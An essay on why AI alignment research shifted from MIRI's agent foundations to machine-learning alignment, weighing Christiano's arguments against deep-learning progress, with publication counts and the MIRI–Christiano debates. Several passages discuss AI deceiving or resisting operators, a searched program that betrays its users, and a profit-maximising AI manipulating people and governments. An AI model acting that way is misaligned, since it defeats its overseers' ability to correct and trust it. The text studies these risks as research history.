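# Why AI alignment research turned to machine learning: persuasion or circumstance

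## The two research programmes and the two explanations

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend for them, especially systems that may one day be more intelligent than the people who build them. In the early 2010s only a handful of researchers worked on it, most of them at or around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, and they mostly wrote mathematics about idealised reasoners. Ten years later most alignment research dealt with machine-learning systems, which get their abilities from training on data and feedback rather than from rules written by a programmer. There are two explanations for this change. One is that researchers were persuaded by arguments, chiefly those of Paul Christiano, who held that people should work on aligning the kind of AI that machine learning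 was already producing. The other is that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, improved so quickly after 2012 that the field might have moved whatever anyone argued.

### The alignment problem and MIRI's agenda

MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the text of a talk, illustrates the problem with a scene from the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom goes on fetching water until the workshop floods. The broom acts without malice and does what Mickey set it to do, which was not quite what he wanted. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, make the more general argument that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very capable system will by default have reasons to acquire resources that people are using,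 and to deceive or resist operators who try to change it. It would not help much if the system understood what its operators had meant. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they still use contraceptives. Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system *aligned* if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

Their paper was MIRI's technical agenda, and the programme in it is usually called *agent foundations*. Most of its topics concern how an ideal agent should reason. One is logical uncertainty. In one example, a box holds a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Standard probability theory assumes that anyone who knows exactly which machine is in the box also knows where the ball will come out. A real reasoner can know every lever and still not have worked it out, and there was no satisfactory theory of what probabilities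 such a reasoner should assign. Another topic is decision theory, where an example is an agent that plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. Neither player can affect the other, so under standard causal reasoning the agent should treat the copy's move as fixed and betray it. But the two are certain to make the same move, and both would do better by cooperating.

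The agenda also covers self-reference and the stability of goals. An agent that builds a smarter successor cannot check in advance everything the successor will do. It might instead reason that its own thinking is sound and that the successor thinks the same way, so the successor's thinking must be sound too. But a formal system that reasons this way about itself becomes inconsistent, a difficulty that goes back to Kurt Gödel. Another topic is how an agent should model a world that it is part of. The last two topics are how to build a system that lets its programmers correct it or switch it off, and how a system could learn human values from examples. These are closer to what an outsider might expect.

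In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares illustrated MIRI's research with the problem of how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. If the task came with a score, from a box that nobody could tamper with, the answer would be known in principle. The program would treat every possible computer program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about the box. It would discard the hypotheses that disagreed with its observations, give more weight to the simpler ones that remained, and take whatever actions they predicted would score highest. It would never need to look inside a hypothesis. Because diamond comes with no score, a program that makes diamond has to look inside its own model of the world, find the carbon atoms there, count the bonds between them, and go on counting correctly after it discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody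 knew how to write that program, even with unlimited computing power.

MIRI's agenda began with problems far from any actual machine, partly because no such machine existed. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the web page that introduces the agenda, explains that people knew little about how anyone would design such systems, so it made sense to develop the basic concepts that would help under any design. Soares and Fallenstein divide a proper understanding of a system into knowing exactly what problem it should solve and knowing why this particular system will solve it. Researchers can start work on the first at once, but the second has to wait until the system exists.

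MIRI's researchers took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could in principle play it perfectly by searching the tree of possible moves. A program that could beat the world champion came more than four decades later. Someone who knew only what Poe knew could not have started writing a practical chess program, and the researchers thought they were in roughly Poe's position.

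MIRI's case for putting theory first also had a part that did not depend on ignorance of how advanced AI would be designed. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search algorithm to design an oscillator, and the search turned the tracks of a circuit board into a radio that picked up and amplified signals from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would never have revealed this. Soares and Fallenstein concluded from cases like this that no amount of testing could justify confidence in a system smarter than its testers. They accepted that poorly understood methods might well produce superintelligence, but doubted that anyone could then align it. So if a plausible design for advanced AI had appeared in 2015, it would have removed only one of MIRI's two reasons for starting with theory.

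### Prosaic alignment

Christiano called the alternative *prosaic*. Prosaic AGI (artificial general intelligence) is human-level AI built by extending known machine-learning methods, with no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is research on making such an AI, and the machine-learning systems that lead to it, do what its operators intend. A researcher who grants that prosaic AGI is possible can no longer use the lack of a design as an excuse, because a rough design already exists.

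MIRI's own list of problems includes one of this kind, which it called informed oversight. In *A new MIRI research program with a machine learning focus*, MIRI (2016) gave the example of a human who wants to train a system to write original stories. The human scores each story, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A plagiarised story may earn a very high score, because the human cannot tell from the page that someone else wrote it first. The problem is how to train the system to produce, alongside each story, a report with the information the human needs to judge it. The same basic method, training a model towards the outputs that people rate more highly, later became standard practice under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

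Nobody could write the diamond program for any computer, however powerful, but anyone with the right training could have started on the storyteller that week and would have had trouble with the scores instead. Soares had considered using rewards too. He noted in his essay for MIRI that a supervisor could press a reward button whenever the system did something that looked useful for making diamonds, which would spare the programmers from having to find carbon atoms in a world-model. He set this approach aside because correct behaviour in a highly intelligent system will not always reduce to maximising a reward that a much less intelligent human controls. This weakness is the main research problem in prosaic alignment.

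The two camps, then, shared some concerns. The 2014 agenda already covered how a system could notice gaps in its training examples and put questions to its operators, and how to keep a system's side effects small. Both problems return in the 2016 list, framed in terms of machine learning. For example, a classifier that has seen tanks only on cloudy days and empty fields only on sunny ones should recognise that a tank in sunshine is ambiguous, and ask. The change was in what kind of machine researchers assumed would have these problems.

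### People, organisations and dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI's predecessor, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000, and at first wanted it to build safe advanced AI (Burden 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). Soares, who wrote the 2014 agenda with his colleague Benya Fallenstein, became MIRI's executive director in 2015. OpenAI, in San Francisco, and DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, build advanced AI, and both came to employ alignment researchers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, became the field's largest funder. The field was tiny when Open Philanthropy arrived. In an early overview, it could point only to a few small institutes, including MIRI, apart from a $10 million gift by Elon Musk to the Future of Life Institute for research grants.

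Christiano was a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley when the same funder consulted him about AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) summarises the conversation. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, he finished his doctorate in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team that worked on aligning language models, then moved to the Alignment Research Center. He had also worked on agent foundations. Soares and Fallenstein cite a technical report on logical uncertainty that he wrote for MIRI in 2014, and a paper on cooperation between programs that he wrote with Yudkowsky and others. He set out his ideas on machine learning in about forty essays, which were supported by a Future of Life Institute grant and are listed in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*.

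| Year | Events |
|---|---|
| 2012 | A deep neural network beats its rivals at recognising images by a wide margin |
| 2013 | MIRI makes technical alignment research its main goal |
| 2014 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*; Soares and Fallenstein write the agent foundations agenda |
| 2015 | Musk makes his gift for safety research; OpenAI starts up in December |
| 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats a champion at Go (March); MIRI announces a machine-learning programme (May); Christiano publishes his main essay on prosaic alignment (November) |
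| 2017 | Christiano joins OpenAI; researchers there and at DeepMind train a system on human comparisons |
| 2020 | OpenAI presents the language model GPT-3 |
| 2021 | Christiano leaves OpenAI and founds the Alignment Research Center |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | Burden describes MIRI's mathematical work as an exception to the field's empirical focus |

### What each explanation predicts

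The persuasion explanation is that alignment research turned to machine learning because arguments for prosaic alignment convinced researchers and funders. The circumstance explanation is that progress in deep learning would have produced the turn regardless of what anyone argued. Burden gives a version of the circumstance explanation, in which people saw from deep learning what advanced AI might look like, and experimental work followed. This is a reasonable historian's summary, but it does not test the persuasion explanation.

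Persuasion is a claim about what actually changed people's minds, while circumstance is a counterfactual claim about what would have happened if one factor had been absent. Both can be true of the same person. Suppose a researcher read Christiano in 2017 and changed subject, but would have done so anyway in 2020 after seeing GPT-3. The arguments in the essays explain why the researcher changed subject in 2017, but they brought the change forward by only three years. For the field as a whole, it may be more useful to ask how much sooner the arguments made the change happen than whether they caused it.

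Still, the two explanations imply different timing. If arguments caused the shift, researchers should have started moving to machine learning soon after the arguments appeared, with Christiano's readers first. If results caused it, the moves should cluster after impressive results, even in years when nobody made a new argument. Dates alone will not settle much, because impressive results came almost every year from 2012 onwards, so nearly any change of mind falls shortly after one.

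It also matters whether the field turned by conversion, with existing researchers taking up different work, or by entry, with new people arriving already doing something else. Persuasion fits most naturally with conversion, in which people who had been proving theorems about ideal agents started training models instead. Growth in machine learning would bring entry, since more and more of the people able to do alignment research would have started out working on neural networks. But an essay can also persuade a student who has not yet worked on anything, or a funder who then pays for a dozen such students, so a wave of newcomers does not by itself count against persuasion.

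People who never read the essays provide a cleaner test. If circumstance explains the turn to machine learning, many of them should have been doing much the same research, because everyone could see the same systems and the same failures. If persuasion was decisive, they should be rare, or their work should look noticeably different. The test is difficult to apply because, by the late 2010s, someone could pick up Christiano's framing from a supervisor or a job advertisement without having read anything he wrote.

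MIRI's senior researchers knew the arguments best, having debated Christiano for years. If the arguments were strong enough to change a field's direction, one would expect them to have persuaded at least some of these researchers. But the dispute was still unresolved in September 2019, when *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal 2019) listed his key disagreements with MIRI's researchers, including his view that nobody yet had good evidence for confident pessimism. This is unsurprising on the circumstance explanation, since familiarity with the essays should matter less than what a person expects from deep learning. It is still weak evidence, because MIRI attracted people who already found its outlook convincing, so its staff were never a fair sample of those whom an argument might persuade.

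The image-recognition results of 2012 came before Christiano's main essays, so he made his arguments in circumstances that had already changed. His own expectations also seem to have changed. In an early post, *Recent AI safety work*, he proposed to ask whether deep learning could yield safe AI if it could yield human-level AI, but he called human-level AI from deep learning "highly improbable". He said this in a parenthesis, and it was hardly a considered forecast, but by November 2016 he was treating it as a real possibility and as the best focus for alignment research. MIRI's programme of May 2016 shows the influence of both circumstance and persuasion. MIRI gave recent progress in deep learning as the reason for the new work, which was to occupy half of its research team, and thanked Yudkowsky and Christiano for seeding many of the ideas.

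Deep learning is not the whole explanation, even though it came first. Soares had seen the same results by July 2015. In the essay for MIRI, he called deep learning "a very powerful and exciting tool" for problems that people already knew how to solve in principle, and for that reason he gave such problems a lower priority in alignment. Around the same time, Christiano was asking how to make deep learning systems safe. The two men had the same evidence but chose different research, so the progress in deep learning by then still left room for argument about what to do next.

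## When the field changed, and by how much

In 2014 almost everyone who worked on AI safety was at MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), the whole field spent $1.75 million that year, nearly all of it at those two organisations. FHI mainly studied long-run strategy, so nearly all technical alignment research was MIRI's, and it had little to do with deep learning. By 2016 more than fifty organisations had some programme on AI safety, and spending had grown to about $6.6 million.

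At the end of 2016 the field was still so small that a few hires at one company noticeably changed the mix of research. MIRI had seven research fellows. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them newly arrived, and OpenAI and Google Brain, another of Google's AI laboratories, probably had about one each. The company figures are rough guesses, based partly on hearsay about hiring. If they are about right, MIRI employed between half and two-thirds of the researchers in these four groups. Its share of the whole field was smaller, because universities had also begun some technical work with grants from the Future of Life Institute.

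### What counts as safety research

Most later estimates count publications instead of people, and they vary widely. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* reports 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. For the same six years, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) found 585 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. The gap exists partly because three conferences publish only a fraction of AI research, but much of it comes from different definitions of safety.

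Broad definitions of the field count papers by topic. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) searched three academic databases for work on ethics, policy, fairness, privacy and explainability as well as value alignment, and found a significant rise in such work since 2015. Explainability contributed most to the growth. Decision trees and fuzzy systems are among the most common keywords in the collection, and neither has much to do with worries about superintelligence.

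Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, also selected papers by topic, but started with groups of papers that cite one another. They kept eight groups, with 15,197 papers, on three subjects: making systems reliable under unusual or hostile conditions, understanding how they work inside, and teaching them goals through human examples or feedback. These papers made up less than 1% of AI research, and Toner and Acharya thought that much of the work on learning goals had motives other than safety, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

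Riedel and Deibel (2020), in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, instead included a paper only if its motivation was the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform society. They excluded it if someone would probably have written it without that concern. The field looks tiny under this rule, with 92 technical papers for 2019 and 82 for 2020. Organisations with an explicit interest in safety produced 73 of the 2019 papers and 50 of the 2020 papers. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the drop in 2020 and warned against drawing strong conclusions from their data.

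The rule is hard to apply even to a single paper. In a comment on the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt pointed out that the database included a paper by Dan Hendrycks that had co-authors at DeepMind, but left out another of his from the same year with four times as many citations. Riedel replied that Hendrycks's papers were borderline, because they would probably have appeared even if nobody worried about transformative AI. Steinhardt accepted that similar papers would probably have come out within three years, but thought it unreasonable to exclude work for that reason.

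The circumstance explanation relies partly on people who reached the same problems for ordinary engineering reasons. Riedel and Deibel deliberately exclude most of these people, and the broad counts mix them with thousands of authors whose work has no connection to alignment.

The conference count falls somewhere in between. A language model classified all 55,794 papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, using their titles and abstracts to separate work on misalignment and the risks of advanced systems from work on fairness, truthfulness or general reliability. It put 2,328 papers in the safety category, including 298 on adversarial robustness, which means resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail. Riedel and Deibel say they could not include every paper on such inputs, because capabilities and near-term safety motivate that research.

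### Who published, and what they published

According to Riedel and Deibel, the largest contributors of technical papers between 2016 and 2020 were the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI. All but FHI worked mainly on machine learning. MIRI, which had dominated technical research in 2014, is not on the list. But by 2020 MIRI kept its research private by default, and its only papers from that year in the database had first come out as preprints several years earlier. Its absence shows that agent foundations had lost its place in the published literature, but is much weaker evidence of how many people still worked on it.

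*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith et al., 2022) gives the most detailed picture of what researchers were writing. In March 2022, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated website where alignment researchers publish informally, and added papers from the preprint server arXiv. The language model SPECTER turned each article's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that articles on similar subjects got similar lists. For forum posts without an abstract, it used the opening paragraphs. An algorithm then sorted the articles into five clusters. It chose five centres, then repeatedly assigned each article to the nearest centre and moved each centre to the middle of its articles, until the clusters settled. The team chose the number of clusters and named each one based on its authors and most common words.

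| Cluster | Subject | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | 988 | 31% |
| Value alignment | Understanding human preferences and keeping AI from acting against them | 670 | 21% |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 19% |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | 567 | 18% |
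| AI governance | Policy, economics and strategy | 383 | 12% |

The clusters add up to 3,201 articles, but the paper's inventory lists 2,845 for the two sources. The paper does not explain the difference.

Foundations was still the largest cluster in 2022, years after the laboratories had started hiring. The two clusters closest to machine learning, tool alignment and agent alignment, were larger together, at 1,160 articles. Foundations was large partly because a few people posted very often. Its five most prolific authors account for up to 45% of its articles, and Stuart Armstrong alone wrote or co-wrote 154. The top five in tool alignment account for at most 13%. A short forum post and a machine-learning paper with more than sixty authors each count as one article. Counting people instead of articles would therefore give foundations a smaller share.

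The collection was also short of recent machine-learning papers. Kirchner and colleagues had extended a bibliography from 2020, and noticed that the number of preprints fell sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept increasing. They suspected that they had missed some preprints, so they trained a classifier to find more, which added 4,621 papers. The cluster sizes do not include these. If they were included and none dealt with foundations, the foundations share would drop from 31% to about 13%. The classifier made a fair number of mistakes, so this is only a rough indication of how much the share depends on which papers are in the collection.

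Kirchner and colleagues also describe foundations research as the historical origin of the field, because it makes up most of the early material. This agrees with the spending figures for 2014. Their growth figures are less useful for dating the turn, because the Alignment Forum only opened in 2018. The number of articles rose from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to more than 400, but some of that increase must come from researchers publishing on the Forum what they would earlier have put in an email or a private document.

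### Conversion and entry

A falling share for agent foundations does not mean that anyone stopped working on it, since conversion and entry both lower the share.

Suppose a field has 20 researchers, 15 of whom work on foundations. Five of the 15 convert to machine learning, and 180 newcomers join, all of them in machine learning. Foundations researchers now number 10 out of 200, so their share has fallen from 75% to 5%. If nobody had converted, it would still have fallen to 7.5%. Two-thirds of the original foundations researchers carried on as before, though the drop from 75% to 5% might suggest a mass change of mind.

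The five conversions may still have mattered. They lower the foundations share by 25 percentage points in the original field of 20 people, from 75% to 50%, but by only 2.5 points in a field of 200. They may also have affected who came later. Suppose the five converts set up the teams that hired the 180 newcomers, and that without the conversions the newcomers would have divided between the two programmes as the original 20 did. Then 135 of the newcomers would have gone into foundations, and the share would have stayed at 75%. So the conversions could explain almost none of the change or all of it, and the totals would be the same in both cases.

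The evidence indicates that most of the field's recent growth came from people outside the community that first worried about alignment. The conference study looked for links between safety papers and a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found links for 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 (56%), but for only 150 of 954 in 2026 (16%). These figures are a lower bound because the search missed perhaps a tenth of the links, but that is far too few to explain the fall in the share. The large foundations cluster of 2022 also fits this account, because it suggests that the older kind of research continued while a bigger field grew around it.

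Some existing researchers also changed subject, including Christiano, who moved from logical uncertainty to machine learning. AI Impacts reports that several key researchers moved from MIRI, FHI and the Future of Life Institute to DeepMind and OpenAI in 2016. It is unclear how many of them changed subject, since some may have moved because they already wanted to work on machine learning. Still, a handful of researchers was a large fraction of the field in 2016, though it would be a negligible fraction in 2026.

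### Which years were the turning points

The broad counts mostly show growth starting around 2015. Juric and colleagues see activity start to rise that year, and McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, found that the papers in their review of value alignment began to appear "in earnest around 2015". Almost none of the robustness papers that Toner and Acharya studied date from before 2014, and their number grew slowly from about 2015 and rapidly from about 2017. Much of that research is about images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a neural network misclassifies them. The two most cited papers on the subject date from 2014 and 2015, so this literature could hardly have grown much sooner. These dates are good evidence that deep learning was creating new safety problems for researchers to study, but weaker evidence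 of when people who already worried about superintelligence changed their research.

*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a collection of 323 events such as publications, grants and the founding of organisations, places the "prosaic turn" later, in 2020 and 2021. The share of events classed as foundations and strategy falls from 67% (six of nine events) in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. These percentages are only a rough measure of the turn, because the earliest period has so few events, the category also covers forecasting, value learning and Bostrom's kind of strategy research, and the collection is much more thorough for recent years. The date of 2020 reflects the founding of new organisations such as Anthropic more than the start of the research itself. The collection traces reward modelling, the forerunner of RLHF, to papers from 2016 and 2017.

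The turn probably began around 2016, when AI companies started to build safety teams, and by about 2019 machine learning probably made up most of the technical work that safety organisations published. The first date is based on rough headcounts. The second depends on how much unpublished work MIRI was doing, and could be off by a year or two. Both dates are before GPT-3, so large language models came too late to have started the turn, though they may have sped it up and made it harder to reverse.

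The largest increase in numbers came later still. The three conferences accepted 9 safety papers out of 2,701 in 2019, 101 out of 6,619 in 2023, and 370 in 2024. The 2026 count, which covers only two of the three conferences, was 999 out of 11,979. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of all accepted papers in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026.

This jump doesn't prove that results moved the field, even though it follows the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The people who produced it were in a very different position from the researchers of 2014–2018. They had seen systems that nobody had seen in 2016, and they joined a field where machine learning was already the normal thing to work on. The count also comes from machine-learning conferences, where theorems about ideal agents are unlikely to appear. Only 27 of the 2,328 safety papers are about agent foundations, but some of that imbalance would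 exist even if the subject were thriving elsewhere.

The totals also cannot show whether a student was reacting to ChatGPT or had a supervisor who had changed direction because of Christiano's essays. To find out why the original field changed, one has to look at the few dozen people who were in it between 2014 and 2018 and what they had read and seen before they changed their work.

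## The case for prosaic alignment and whom it moved

Researchers who worked on alignment between 2014 and 2018 could find the case for studying machine learning in Christiano's essays, especially the one he published in November 2016. In it, he argued that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. This claim was more modest than it sounds, because he did not predict that AGI would be prosaic and only gave it a probability of more than 10%.

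### The 2016 essay

Christiano took prosaic AGI seriously because he knew of no convincing argument against it and because, over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required programmers to understand how thinking works. He guessed that someone in 1990, if forced to describe concretely how an AGI might work, could already have given roughly this kind of system a 10–20% probability.

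He expected such a system to come from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score and so works best for goals that a computer can measure. He imagined a company that runs itself and learns to maximise profit. It might make cheaper widgets than any human firm, but it might also manipulate people and influence governments. Its shareholders would benefit only while they controlled its hardware, and legal limits would hold only while it was weaker than the people enforcing them. Nobody knew how to train it on what the shareholders really wanted. An agreement to hold such systems back would be fragile, because anyone who broke it would gain an economic advantage.

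MIRI had argued that nobody could do much about a particular design before it existed. Christiano replied that most of the missing details, such as the network's architecture, made little difference to the alignment ideas people then had. Even if the details were decisive, not knowing them would reduce researchers' productivity only by a limited factor. Suppose AGI could follow any of four equally likely designs, and research on one is useless for the others. A researcher who picks a design today has a one in four chance of doing useful work, so knowing the right design in advance would make that researcher four times as productive. In general, the gain is at most one divided by the probability of the most likely design. More information would therefore be welcome, but the lack of it was a poor reason to delay research. Researchers also had no fundamentally new idea to wait for, since prosaic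 AGI would not need one.

Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times more if AI arrives within 15 years than if it arrives later. He reasoned that the work has diminishing returns, and that fewer people will have worked on the problem if AI comes soon. He also thought that AGI was much more likely to be prosaic if it came soon.

His last premise was that nobody had shown prosaic alignment to be infeasible. Proving that a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible one, which is about as hard as proving that nobody can break into a computer system. If the problem was hopeless, he thought it important to find out. People would then know that they could not build AGI first and catch up on alignment afterwards, and good evidence of this might persuade AI researchers to build something else. So he expected research on prosaic alignment to be worthwhile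 whether or not it succeeded.

### What the argument supports

An example with invented numbers illustrates how these judgements combine, though Christiano did not make such a calculation himself. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives within 15 years. If it does, there is a 40% chance that it is prosaic, and if it comes later, the chance is only 5%. The overall probability of prosaic AGI is then 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 12%. Now count an hour of work as worth ten times as much if AGI arrives within 15 years. The prosaic cases have a weight of 10 × 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.84, and all cases together have a weight of 10 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 2.8. A researcher who thinks prosaic AGI only 12% likely would therefore give it 30% of the weight when deciding what to work on.

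In 2016 this would have justified moving some people into a neglected subject, but hardly the whole field. If the same researcher then saw much better machine-learning systems and raised the first two numbers to 50% and 90%, the share would rise to 82%.

| Chance that AGI comes soon | Chance that it is prosaic if soon | Overall chance of prosaic AGI | Share of importance | Share if work on it is a tenth as effective |
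|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 12% | 30% | 4% |
| 50% | 40% | 22.5% | 37% | 6% |
| 20% | 90% | 22% | 66% | 16% |
| 50% | 90% | 47.5% | 82% | 32% |

Prosaic AGI has almost the same overall probability in the two middle rows, but its share of importance is 37% in one and 66% in the other. With these numbers, a researcher who becomes convinced that any early AGI would be prosaic should change plans much more than one who only comes to expect AGI sooner. Both beliefs depend heavily on what AI systems can do. Christiano's reasoning could justify acting on a small probability, but prosaic alignment needed new evidence to become the dominant subject.

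The last column is for someone who accepts the forecasts but thinks an hour spent on prosaic alignment achieves only a tenth as much as an hour spent preparing for other kinds of AGI. For this person, the new evidence raises the weight that prosaic alignment deserves from 4% to only 32%. So a researcher at MIRI could take deep learning seriously and still have a reason to continue working on agent foundations.

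The essay's conclusion also did not require the turn that followed, because its premises are about what kind of machine people will build and leave open what kind of research would make it safe. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, points out in *What just happened?* (2026) that people could build an AGI without understanding intelligence and then use a theory of intelligence to align it. He is now enthusiastic about agent foundations for this reason. He blames some of the confusion on the name, since "prosaic AI alignment" could mean aligning prosaic AI or aligning AI by prosaic methods. A theorist could accept every premise in the essay and keep proving theorems, as long as the theorems had some bearing on neural networks.

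### The dispute with MIRI

MIRI's researchers mostly rejected the premise about feasibility, because they doubted that anyone could align a system built by poorly understood methods. Around the same time, Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, wrote an account of the disagreement based on many conversations with Christiano, Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein. It lists the intuitions behind each approach, and Soares confirmed that it captured some of his main ones.

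The two sides had the same basic fears about highly intelligent systems and agreed that patching one failure would usually leave the cause in place. They disagreed about what could justify trusting a system. MIRI's researchers wanted to understand why a system did what it did. A chess program that picks the move with the best worst-case outcome is doing an idealised version of what a human player does, so its programmers can explain its choices. A neural network that learned to predict which mathematical statements are true would have to handle logical uncertainty somehow, but its designers would understand that problem no better than before. They would have a useful predictor, but could not explain its reasoning well enough to know how it would behave in a new situation.

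Taylor also described a danger in finding AI by brute search. If engineers search through short programs for one that does well on a large set of tasks, they check only performance, so the winning program could have any goals. In Taylor's extreme example, the program simulates a universe in which a civilisation evolves, works out that somebody outside is using its answers, and answers well until it can betray them. Nobody expected this to happen literally, but it illustrates that good test results do not reveal what produced them.

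Christiano drew less pessimistic conclusions from the lack of a solution. In his experience as a theorist, most technical problems turn out to be either solvable or impossible for a reason that someone can state, so he proposed alternating between suggesting solutions and looking for fundamental obstacles. He also thought that alignment researchers were too few to invent better AI than everybody else, so they needed a way to align whatever other people built. His approach depended on checking a sample of the system's decisions. A person could spend a day on a decision the AI made in a second, because only a small fraction would need checking and other AI systems could help.

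Taylor found all of these intuitions at least somewhat compelling and remained fairly optimistic about Christiano's approach. The account suggests that the two programmes might fit together, with theory supplying an ideal algorithm far too slow to run and Christiano's methods turning it into a practical system based on deep learning. So at least one person at MIRI took his arguments seriously enough to build them into a plan while MIRI was starting its own machine-learning programme.

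In the discussion of Taylor's account, the computer engineer Wei Dai was more pessimistic than either camp. Dai argued that because human values are complicated, an aligned AI would need parts that an AI with a simple goal would not, and someone would have to design, maintain and secure them. Dai also doubted that the research would show alignment to be clearly impossible. Dai thought efficient aligned AI could almost certainly exist but might take far longer to build, for many untidy reasons. And if someone did prove that one design was impossible to align, the people who needed convincing would assume that another design would work. This is a good objection to Christiano's claim that even failure would be useful.

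Christiano replied that he was looking for a method that could turn the products of any AI project into an aligned system, at a cost that grew more slowly than the cost of the project. He had earlier spoken of a fixed amount of extra work, but he withdrew this as too strong when Dai asked exactly what he meant. He saw no reason to assume that alignment would add 100% to the cost of a system rather than 1%. But he admitted that his method might not work for some designs. A translation program, for example, could build a model of how people judge translations and then search for the text that the model rates highest. He thought this case might well show that his most ambitious goal was impossible.

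Dai's other worry was that aligned systems would have to wait while humans slowly settled hard philosophical questions about their own values, and that unaligned systems would get ahead in the meantime. Christiano treated such questions like any other possible danger after AI, such as a destructive new technology, and tried to work out how much they reduced the value of alignment research. If P1 is the probability that humanity learns to coordinate before dangerous AI arrives, and P2 is the probability that it does so before the next danger, then solving alignment is worth 1 − P1 when there is no next danger. When there is one, solving alignment helps only if it gives humanity enough time to coordinate, so it is worth P2 − P1. With P1 at 0.3 and P2 at 0.65, the value falls from 0.7 to 0.35.

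Christiano argued that the value would fall by no more than half. This assumes that humanity, having failed to coordinate before AI, would have at least an even chance of coordinating before the next danger, which Dai thought far too optimistic. But Dai was not trying to stop either programme and only wanted people to pursue other approaches as well. The exchange had little force as an objection to doing prosaic alignment at all.

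The dispute over feasibility continued with little progress. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, Christiano put the chance that someone would completely solve alignment on paper in advance at one in three or better, and guessed that MIRI's researchers put it close to zero. He had worked on many problems that looked hopeless after a few attempts but were solved after ten years, so he considered early failures weak evidence that a problem was unsolvable. He also compared the problem to animal breeding. He thought people might well succeed if they tried to breed a friendly, docile animal slightly smarter than humans, and that the new animal could help breed the next one. MIRI's researchers doubted that the friendliness would survive a radical change in intelligence. Christiano said he did not really understand why their intuitions differed so much from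 his.

Christiano also said that very few people in machine learning agreed with MIRI's pessimism or even understood where it came from. Researchers who had never understood MIRI's view did not need him to refute it. They might have needed convincing that advanced AI was dangerous, but once convinced, they would probably have started with neural networks anyway. The essay's case against waiting could change the plans only of people who were already inclined to wait. Those people were few in 2016, but they made up a large part of the alignment field.

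### Gradual takeoff

The choice of research programme also depended on how quickly AI would improve once it neared human ability, a period known in the field as takeoff. In Taylor's account, Soares hoped that one well-aligned project would get far ahead of the others, perhaps because its AI would improve very fast. That project could then use its own carefully understood design without being overtaken. If AI instead improves gradually and in many places at once, an aligned system has to compete with systems built using whatever methods work best. Gradual progress also gives researchers weaker systems to learn from before the stakes become very high.

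In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that progress would be gradual. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and even this will transform the world. In a summary posted the same year, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he called takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Even a slow takeoff would mean much faster growth than in recent years, since an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and the world economy has been growing at about 3%.

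Christiano thought the best argument on the other side came from comparing humans with chimpanzees. If the last system before AGI is like a chimp, it will be nearly useless, and the arrival of AGI will be a shock. He replied that evolution never selected chimps for their ability to do science, whereas developers will select every AI for its usefulness, so the system just before AGI should be much more useful than a chimp.

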